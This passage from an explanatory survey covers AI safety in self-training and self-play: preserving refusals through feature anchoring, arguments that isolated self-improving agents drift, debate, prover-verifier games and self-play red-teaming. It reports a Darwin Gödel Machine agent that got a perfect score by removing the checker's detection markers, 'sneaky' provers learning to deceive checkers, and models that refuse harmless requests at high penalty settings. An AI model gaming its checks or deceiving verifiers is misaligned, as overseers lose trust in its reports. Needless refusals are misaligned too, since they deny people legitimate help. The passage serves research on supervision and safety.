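Liu and colleagues tried to preserve refusals by protecting the parts of the model that produce them. They used a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many features, then used 1,429 harmful prompts to identify the less than 2% of features that contributed most to refusals. Switching these features off in the Llama model reduced its refusal rate from 96.2% to 48.7%, whereas changing the same number of random features had no consistent effect.

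During self-training, a penalty keeps these features close to their original activity. Each update to the weights $\theta$ becomes

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(g_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,g_{\text{anchor}}),$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the update, $g_{\text{task}}$ is the direction that improves the task reward, and $g_{\text{anchor}}$ is the direction that increases the change in the protected features. A larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to protecting them.

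With this method, all three models kept refusing more than 95% of harmful requests and improved at their tasks about as much as unprotected models. The refusal rate also stayed above 95% in a longer test of 5,000 steps. By comparison, adding a separate model that penalised unsafe answers slowed the loss of refusals but reduced the gains on the tasks.

A larger $\lambda$ strengthens this protection but also makes a model refuse more harmless requests. In one test on the Llama model, the refusal rate was about 90% at $\lambda = 0.5$ and above 95% at 0.8, but at 0.8 the model also refused just under 18% of harmless requests. The paper gives the value used in its experiments as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another, so it's unclear how much over-refusal came with the main results.

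The method also preserves only the refusals people had already taught the model, so it can't help with a danger that the original safety training missed. A model can also refuse every request on a test and still pursue a badly chosen goal elsewhere.

### Is the erosion inevitable?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, claim that a group of agents can't keep improving itself, remain isolated from outside correction and stay safe. They treat safety as agreement with an ideal distribution $\pi^*$ of outputs that people would approve of, and measure departure from it as

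$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,P_t) = \sum_z \pi^*(z)\log\frac{\pi^*(z)}{P_t(z)}.$$

Here $P_t(z)$ is the probability that the agents produce output $z$ in round $t$. The sum grows when the agents rarely produce outputs that are common in the ideal distribution.

Their argument relies partly on the data-processing inequality, which can't by itself prove a decline. A more useful part applies the chance loss of rare outputs to safe behaviour. If one output in 10,000 is a refusal, a sample of 8,000 outputs has a 45% chance of containing none:

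$$(1-0.0001)^{8000} \approx 0.45.$$

A training round that contains no refusals does not directly reinforce refusing. The other examples in the round may or may not weaken that behaviour, so it can erode this way but won't necessarily.

Wang and colleagues tested agents based on Qwen3-8B over 20 rounds of closed training. Under attacks designed to get past refusals, the average harmfulness of the agents' answers rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale, and their accuracy on a test of truthfulness fell. Agents that kept fixed weights but accumulated shared memories lost their resistance to attack more slowly, but their truthfulness fell faster. The paper also describes selected conversations from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but these anecdotes can't establish a general limit.

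The protected models are a partial counterexample, since they kept refusing through 5,000 steps. But the penalty kept comparing them with a model that people had made safe, so they weren't isolated in the sense the argument requires.

### Safety when the products keep changing

Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Clune and Joel Lehman argued in 2020 that people want open-ended systems, which keep inventing new tasks, to be both creative and controllable, and that these aims conflict. Restrictions tight enough to prevent harmful discoveries that nobody predicted may also rule out the discoveries that make the system useful. They proposed studying this trade-off in artificial life, where researchers have long experience of evolving systems that surprise them.

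In 2025, Ivaxi Sheth and colleagues extended the argument, warning that a system that keeps changing and building on its own products is hard to predict and keep aligned. A safety test covers only what the system has produced so far. OMNI's filter doesn't solve this problem, because it selects interesting tasks, and dangerous tasks can be very interesting.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system from a team that included Clune, keeps an archive of coding agents that rewrite their own code. In one experiment, the researchers wanted to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the checking program used to detect false claims. The researchers could trace this because the archive recorded each agent's ancestry. They also ran the agents in restricted computing environments with time limits.

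Wang and colleagues suggest using an outside verifier to remove unsafe or false material before the agents train on it. They also recommend periodic safety checks and measures to preserve variety. A simple verifier could apply written rules or compare claims with a fixed collection of facts. This is a data gate like the one that rejects faulty Python programs, but it is much harder to build because no program can reliably identify everything people would consider harmful.

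### Using self-play to supply the supervision

Some researchers hope to use competition between AI systems to help people judge work they couldn't easily check alone. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method called debate, in which two copies of a model take turns making short statements to defend different answers to a question. A human judge picks the winner, and self-play trains both copies to win.

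Suppose two debaters disagree about who must pay for a damaged shipment under a 300-page contract. One quotes a clause that makes the seller responsible, and the other points to an exception on page 212. The judge can then compare two short passages without reading the rest. The method relies on a false answer being harder to defend than a true one against a capable opponent looking for mistakes.

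In theory, debate can greatly expand the range of questions a judge can settle. A judge with limited time who hears from one expert can settle questions whose answers have short, checkable proofs, the class NP. Irving and colleagues showed that with perfect debaters, the same judge could settle every question in PSPACE, which includes NP and many problems of working out which player can force a win in a game. They also ran a small experiment in which a program had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% when two debaters chose them.

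In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues gave language-model debaters a story that the judges couldn't read. Human judges answered 88% of questions about it correctly after a debate, compared with 60% without one. The researchers made the debaters more persuasive mainly by selecting among several possible arguments, rather than training them through self-play.

In 2024, Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael used self-play to train models to win debates about a text, which raised the accuracy of a language model acting as judge by about four percentage points. Training a single model to persuade the judge without an opponent did not improve accuracy, which suggests that the opponent matters. The gain is modest, and the judge did not have the text, which the debaters could quote. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found mixed results in 2024 when the judge had the same information as the debaters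 but was a weaker model. That case is closer to the problem of supervising systems more capable than people.

A dishonest debater might also build an argument so long that neither side can locate the mistake. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a remedy in which one debater breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. Their guarantee is theoretical and applies only if the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those estimates.

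Prover-verifier games aim for solutions that are easier to check. In a 2024 version by Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI, a large model called the prover writes solutions to school mathematics problems, and a smaller verifier estimates whether each is correct. Training repeats two steps:

1. The verifier learns to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones, using the known answers.
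2. The prover learns to convince the verifier in two roles. The helpful role earns rewards for convincing correct solutions, and the sneaky role for convincing incorrect ones.

The sneaky role gives the verifier harder examples, much as AlphaStar's exploiters exposed weaknesses in its main agents. Over training, the helpful solutions became clearer, and people working under time limits got better at checking them. The sneaky solutions also became more deceptive, and people got worse at spotting their errors. The game needs an answer key to determine which solutions are correct, which limits its use on problems that nobody can solve.

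Self-play can also produce safety tests. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), one model alternates between writing harmful prompts and defending against them, and a separate reward model determines the result. Existing safety training can interfere with writing attacks. A Llama model refused to write them 25.27% of the time, compared with less than 0.11% for the Qwen models. A version of Llama altered to remove its refusals still refused 7.21% of the time. The defender learns to avoid what the reward model classifies as harmful, so training doesn't correct any harm that the reward model fails to detect.

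In debate, a person or a model standing in for one makes the final decision. A judge model trained alongside the debaters could develop the same faults as other models that judge their own work. Debate can help a judge find out whether a plan would achieve a goal, but the judge must already have some view of which goals are worth achieving. Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that using AI systems to help supervise others is unlikely to work for future reinforcement learning agents. The debate experiments with language models don't settle that question, because those models learned much of their behaviour by imitating people.
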